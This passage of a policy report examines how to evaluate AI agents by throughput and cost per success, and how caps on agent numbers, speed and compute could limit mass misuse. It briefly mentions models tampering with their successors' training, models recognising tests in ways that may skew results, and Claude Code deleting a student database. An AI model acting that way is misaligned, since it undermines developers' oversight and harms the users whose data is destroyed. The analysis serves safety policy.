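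Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. It reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the worst outcomes, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and covers other misuse under different policies. Even so, an agent below expert level could most easily meet its threshold for misaligned systems, which applies to systems with "extensive access to sensitive assets" and only a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors.

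A model reaches Google's cyber threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", where "scale" means the size of the harm. Expected harm rises with the number of attempts, so an evaluator could count attempts, but the wording doesn't require it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, notes that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability, so outsiders may never learn whether Google counted attempts.

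In version 3.1 Google also added a lower level for weapons that could do "significant but not severe harm". Google says it may add levels for other risks, and a similar level for cyberattacks would be a natural place to count many small attacks. Google recommends against costly security for manipulation, partly because that harm has a "lower velocity" and society can defend itself. OpenAI gives slow harm less weight for much the same reason.

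Cost appears in these documents mostly where AI would replace researchers. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its staff at a cost "within a factor of 5", and Google asks for "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Neither company sets a cost condition for replacing a criminal's labour, although a gang deciding between workers and agents would also compare their costs.

### What a throughput test would report

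A throughput test would give a model and its harness a fixed budget and many targets, then count what they achieved. Evaluators already report some of the figures such a test would produce.

| Measure | What it would reveal | Closest existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per success, including failed tries | Whether an attack would pay | AISI and Irregular's hacking tests |
| Success against number of tries | Where retries stop helping | Brown and colleagues; Epoch AI; AISI |
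| Results with many concurrent instances | Whether copies repeat one another's failures or get in one another's way | Kim and colleagues, with up to four agents |
| Length of unattended running | How many instances one person can supervise | AISI's 32-step network, indirectly |
| Detection by active defenders | How many tries an attacker gets | RAND's researchers have called for such tests |

Cost per success can mislead unless the evaluator measures it at several budgets. Suppose agents A and B each spread their budget over as many of 500 simulated networks as they can. A has a 60% chance of getting into any network on each try. B averages 5% because it gets into 50 of the networks on half its tries and can never get into the other 450.

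| Budget | Networks A enters | Networks B enters |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3 | 25 |
| $2,500 | 15 | 48 |
| $10,000 | 60 | 50 |

B has an eightfold lead at $500, but by $2,500 it has entered nearly all the networks it can, and at $10,000 it has fallen behind. A single figure for cost per success would not show this reversal.

To measure the effect of concurrency, an evaluator could run 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instances of an agent against the same set of targets. If 100 instances broke into far fewer than ten times as many networks as 10 instances did, the evaluator could check whether they all failed at the same obstacle, duplicated each other's work or triggered the defences.

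How long an agent can run unattended determines how many instances one operator can use. If an instance needs five minutes of help every two hours, one person can keep about 24 going. If it needs the same help every 20 hours, one person can keep about 240 going, even if the agent is no better at any single task. METR's time horizon doesn't measure this, because a four-hour task counts as four hours whether the agent finishes it unaided or needs constant rescue by its harness.

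Companies have begun to account for retries in their tests, but mainly to find the most a model can do. According to the policy history published by Anthropic (2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked "best-of-N" prompting, which means generating several answers and keeping the best. It judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low and began tracking such gaps. Google aims to test models with suitable harnesses and computing power, and acknowledges that other people may put much more effort than its evaluators into drawing out a model's abilities.

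### Cost, realism and whether skill predicts the rest

Measuring low success rates takes many tries. With five tries per challenge, agent B would fail all five about 77% of the time and look the same as an agent with no chance. Even 50 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of almost 6%, which is higher than B's. The same limit applies to tests of safeguards. Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 trials for customers without special approval, but 50 trials can't rule out a true success rate of one in 20 or 30.

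Looking for a success rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tries, which would cost $300,000 at A's price and $3,000 at B's. The main concern is the number of cheap agents, and these are also the cheapest to test. The targets could cost more than the agents, because testers would have to build hundreds of different networks. Copies of one network would all have the same weaknesses, so the test would measure little more than how well agents can break into that network.

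The result also depends on the mix of targets. The Cairn agents got into about one site in 12, and the French-speaking operator whom Talos studied got data from about one system in 170. At $4 a try, a breach would cost $48 at the first rate and $680 at the second, a 14-fold difference that could come entirely from the choice of targets. Evaluators could reduce this problem by reporting results separately for neglected, ordinary and well-defended targets, and comparing those results with records of real attacks. Google already revises its assessments based on incidents after release.

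Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reports that Google's new model recognises tests much more often than before, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. A model might recognise a test with five hundred invented companies more easily than one with a single carefully built network. The blogger also complains that many scores in Google's 217-page safety report are impossible to interpret, whereas dollars per successful break-in would be easy to understand.

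A more basic objection is that skill on single tasks already predicts everything else, so a throughput test would rank models in the same order at greater expense. Some evidence from hard tasks supports this. AISI found that stronger models gain more from extra tokens, and the weaker models solved none of the Erdős conjectures. A test of skill is probably a good guide to how a model would perform against one well-defended company.

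On easy targets, price matters too. If a company cut a model's price by 90%, an attacker could make ten times as many attempts for the same money, but the model's skill score would not change. Price may partly explain why most criminals using ARTEX chose DeepSeek's Flash models.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives another reason not to worry much about volume. It argues that small-scale misuse will probably be noticed before large-scale misuse happens, and that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. That is a sensible defence for commercial models if the warning comes early enough. In the Cairn campaign, agents entered the sites of more than 100 companies within about three weeks. Nobody can withdraw a model that criminals have already downloaded, so evaluators would have to measure the throughput of such models before release.

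An evaluator could test the claim about skill by running ten models of different price and ability in the same harness, against the same mix of targets, and ranking them by tasks solved and by successes per dollar. If the two rankings agreed, regulators could keep using skill tests, which are cheaper. If small, cheap models ranked highest on successes per dollar, regulators would also need throughput tests for models that a skill test would clear.

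## Limits on how many agents run and how fast they act

A capability ceiling would still allow any number of mediocre agents to run. An action-rate limit would restrict how many agents may run or how fast they may act. The model provider, the cloud company that rents out the computers, or the website, bank or exchange that the agents contact could enforce such a limit, or it could be built into the chips.

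### Limits on accounts

Companies that run models for customers already cap how fast each account can use them. Cloudflare, an internet company, allows each account 20 requests a minute to each of three Chinese models, or 50 if the customer pays in advance, according to its *Limits*. At 20 requests a minute, or 28,800 a day, one account could hold 1,440 conversations on a single model if each scam target needed 20 replies a day. That is about 14 times as many as Koorimannil, the trafficked worker in Myanmar, held. Using all three models would triple the number.

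Customers can also cap their own spending. OpenAI lets them set a hard limit on a project, and requests fail once spending reaches it, while Anthropic offers monthly caps for an organisation and the workspaces within it, according to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026). These caps protect customers from their own runaway agents, but a criminal has no reason to set one.

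Falling prices weaken any cap set in dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At $4 per attempt, the cost in the Cairn campaign, a $100 monthly cap pays for 25 attempts. After one year of price declines at that rate, the same cap would pay for about 325.

Agents that act at the same moment can also overshoot a cap. Cloudflare's budgeting tool records the cost of a request only after it finishes, so a burst can briefly exceed the limit, according to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*. If $5 remained and 1,000 instances each sent a $1 request at once, all might go through. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that cloud quotas and rolling financial limits depend on running totals, so software that checks each request on its own can't enforce them.

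### Identifying agents and their owners

A limit per agent works only if someone can tell one agent from another. Cloudflare lets a customer give each agent its own budget, but the customer assigns the identifiers that distinguish the agents. That is enough for a company managing its own agents, but a dishonest operator could invent any number of identifiers.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles for agent identity. Under these principles, every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, have access that its owner can revoke, and leave a record that it can't alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. For example, agents often share credentials, so it can be unclear which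 one acted. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that even the US government has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Cloud companies could check the identity of the person running the agents instead of the agents themselves, as banks do with new customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. If someone split 10,000 agents evenly across accounts at 50 companies, each company would see only 200 of them unless the companies shared records that linked the accounts to one person.

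### Limits at the receiving end

A website or bank can limit agents no matter which model they use. But Kaithapuram (2026), in *Your Agent Is an API Client. Defend It Like One*, warns that agents with valid credentials can still overwhelm a service, so a correct password isn't enough reason to let them continue.

A limit on requests per minute catches only some harmful agents. An agent that makes 59 requests a minute stays below a limit of 60 but still makes almost 85,000 a day. A legitimate agent, by contrast, may make 10 to 50 requests in a few seconds to finish one task and then stop for minutes, according to Zuplo's *How to Rate Limit AI Agents Beyond Request Counts*. Zuplo, which sells software for controlling such traffic, recommends combining short-term limits with hourly or longer totals.

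How well a limit works also depends on what the website counts. Attackers who guess passwords can spread their attempts over thousands of internet addresses, so a limit on each address would have to be very low to stop them. A limit on failed logins to each account, like the locks that stopped most of Storm-0940's guesses, applies wherever the attempts come from. It works less well when an attacker tries one common password on each of a million accounts, because no single account receives many failures.

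### Aguirre's cap on computing power

Aguirre would limit computing power rather than the number of agents. He would ban any model that uses more than 10^27 operations in total, including training, or runs at more than 10^20 operations a second. Scaling up his rough equivalents for a hundredth of that speed puts the running limit at about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 10,000 of its newer B200 chips, which would cost around $500 million.

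The cap would allow a great many agents. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia measured 57.5 agents running at once on each GB300 chip, compared with 1.4 on an older H200. If a GB300 counted the same as a B200, and an H200 the same as an H100, the cap would allow about 575,000 agents on the newer chips and 140,000 on the older ones. These totals are only a rough guide because they rest on a manufacturer's figures for one model.

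An unchanged cap on computing power would allow more agents to run every year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's AI chips could run 4.6 times as many agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier, although their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the method has a large margin of error, since one chip achieved only about half its predicted throughput in a test.

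The cap also applies to each connected system separately. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, a computation counts towards an output only if changing it could change that output. Ten thousand scam conversations that share no information would therefore count as separate systems, each far below the limit. Even if they counted as one system, they would need only about 174 GB300 chips, less than 2% of what the cap allows. Aguirre designed the cap to prevent superintelligence, and it does little to limit large numbers of weak agents.

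Aguirre's proposals for the chips themselves are more useful here. A chip could do a fixed amount of work and then stop until a remote authority renews its licence. It could also limit how fast a model runs, or refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list. These controls would work on downloaded models as well as commercial ones. But he would require regular remote permission only for connected clusters capable of at least 10^18 operations a second, or about 100 B200 chips. By Nvidia's figures, a cluster just below that size could run more than 5,000 agents, and an operator could use several unconnected clusters.

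Aguirre acknowledges that a fixed limit would apply to ever smaller clusters as chips get faster, and that better algorithms might require lowering the limit. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

### How many tries a cap could allow

The formula for repeated attempts can be turned around to show how many tries keep the chance of any success below a chosen level. If *p* is the chance of success per try and *R* is the highest acceptable total chance, then

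number of tries = ln(1 − R) ÷ ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *R* at 10%, the answer is roughly 0.105 ÷ *p*.

| Chance of success per try | Most tries that keep the total below 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,053 |
| 0.1% | 105 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 5% | 2 |
| 10% or more | None |

A cap on the number of tries can't fully replace a limit on skill, because the cap has to shrink by about half whenever an agent becomes twice as likely to succeed. Once the agent succeeds in one try out of ten, even one try is too many, and the cap becomes a ban on using that agent against that kind of target.

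Setting a limit on attempts also requires measuring skill. Suppose regulators allow 105 tries because they believe an agent succeeds once in 1,000. If it really succeeds once in 100, the chance of at least one success is 65%. Rates that low are expensive to confirm, and a better harness or a larger token budget can raise them after testing ends. The formula overstates the danger when some targets are impossible for the agent, but that error is on the safe side.

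The number of operators matters as much as the number of tries each one makes. If ten operators each stay just within a limit that allows a 10% chance of success, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The risk also grows over time. Ten tries a month, each with a 1% chance of success, give a 70% chance of at least one success over a year. A monthly limit is safe in the long run only if defenders use the extra time to fix the weakness.

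The main benefit of a speed limit is that it gives defenders time. If a security team checks its alerts every four hours, an agent limited to one attempt every 24 minutes can make ten attempts between checks, while an agent without the limit could make thousands.

A 10% ceiling makes sense when a single success would be catastrophic. For cumulative harm, regulators could instead limit the expected loss. Suppose they would tolerate $1 million of damage from one operator and each breach costs $10,000 to repair. At the Cairn campaign's success rate of one in 12, they would allow 1,200 attempts, about as many as the campaign made, whereas the 10% rule would allow only one.

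### Knight Capital and circuit breakers

Financial regulators have dealt for years with automated programs that act faster than people can supervise them. On August 1, 2012, the order system of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, malfunctioned and sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013).

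The program was simple and had no expert skill. Knight had left a defective, unused function in it, and a faulty update in late July reactivated that function. The program could then no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. Before the market opened, another Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and a basic limit would have stopped the program quickly. If the firm had capped it at 100 orders for every customer order, it would have sent at most 21,200 orders, which would have taken about 14 seconds at its average pace.

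The SEC's market access rule, which took effect in 2011 according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, already made such controls compulsory. Mondaq explains that brokers must have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders, and against orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. The rule described the right protection, but nobody had made sure that Knight's controls worked. The SEC found that Knight didn't compare the orders leaving its system with those coming in, and hadn't linked the account that received the trades to its automated limits on the firm's total exposure. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, without admitting or denying the findings.

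Circuit breakers act on the whole market instead of one firm. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index normally pauses all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020. They did not stop the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, because the Dow Jones index fell just over 9% and the threshold at the time was 10%. A five-second pause on a futures exchange halted the fall in one important contract that day, but some shares later traded for a penny.

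Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. These didn't prevent Knight's losses either, because they trigger only when a share's price changes sharply, and a firm can build up a ruinous position in many shares without moving each price that far. An equivalent for AI agents would have the same weakness. A bank that paused transfers to new accounts whenever fraud reports jumped might stop a sudden wave of scams, but a gang that took a little from each of many banks would not trigger the pause.

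### What existing rules limit

Financial law sets the clearest limits on how fast automated systems can act. The market access rule applies whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent chooses the trades. European Union rules in force since 2018 also require trading venues to limit how many unfilled orders a firm may send for each completed trade.

AI laws and standards have concentrated on matters other than the number and speed of agents, such as the safety frameworks and reports that California's SB 53 requires. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, prioritizes industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. Identity standards could later make a cap on the number of agents enforceable. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity does concern scale,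 but crossing it triggers safeguards on the model rather than a cap on agents.

Companies such as Cloudflare limit requests per minute, but they choose these limits to suit their capacity and customers, and can raise them when they have more chips.

### Getting around a cap

Criminals can run downloaded models on their own computers, where no provider counts their requests, and can keep using copies of a tool after its developer withdraws it, as happened with ARTEX. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on the freely downloadable DeepSeek V4 Pro. But criminals without millions of dollars to buy the chips needed for thousands of agents would have to rent or steal them, so checks by cloud companies would catch some operators. Limits at websites and banks would apply to the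 rest.

Operators can also open more accounts when a company limits or closes theirs, but a cap would still raise their costs. If each account allowed ten break-in attempts and cost $70 to $100, the price of a fake social media profile, the Cairn group's cost per breach would have risen from about $50 to between $130 and $170. That increase would protect only the least valuable shops.

Stolen accounts and computers cost even less. The beginner who broke into 14 companies ran his agents from a server he had hacked. A customer's spending cap helps here because it limits a thief as well as the owner.

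### The cost to lawful users

A low limit on the number of agents would also stop a lot of legitimate work. Epoch AI estimates that chips produced through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Li and Bye calculate that this many agents, working nonstop, would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Demand may be much lower than the hardware could support. But OpenAI already had about 1,200 agents running in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, so a company may have a legitimate reason to run a thousand.

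Regulators could avoid much of this burden by limiting particular actions. A company that sets 10,000 agents to check its own code affects nobody else. Few people need to try passwords on 10,000 strangers' computers, and security firms that do could apply for permission. Messages to strangers are harder to regulate because salespeople, recruiters and charities also send them in bulk. A cap on volume would not have stopped Claude Code from deleting the student database, because a destructive command needs to run only once.

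*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a legal maximum on how much agency a system may have. This could indirectly limit how many agents run, because people would have to supervise them. If each agent needed a person's approval every ten minutes and each approval took one minute, one person could supervise ten agents, and 10,000 agents would need 1,000 people. Companies might accept that staffing cost for payments or changes to live systems, but it would remove much of the reason for using agents on routine work. A criminal with a downloaded model could remove the approval requirement.
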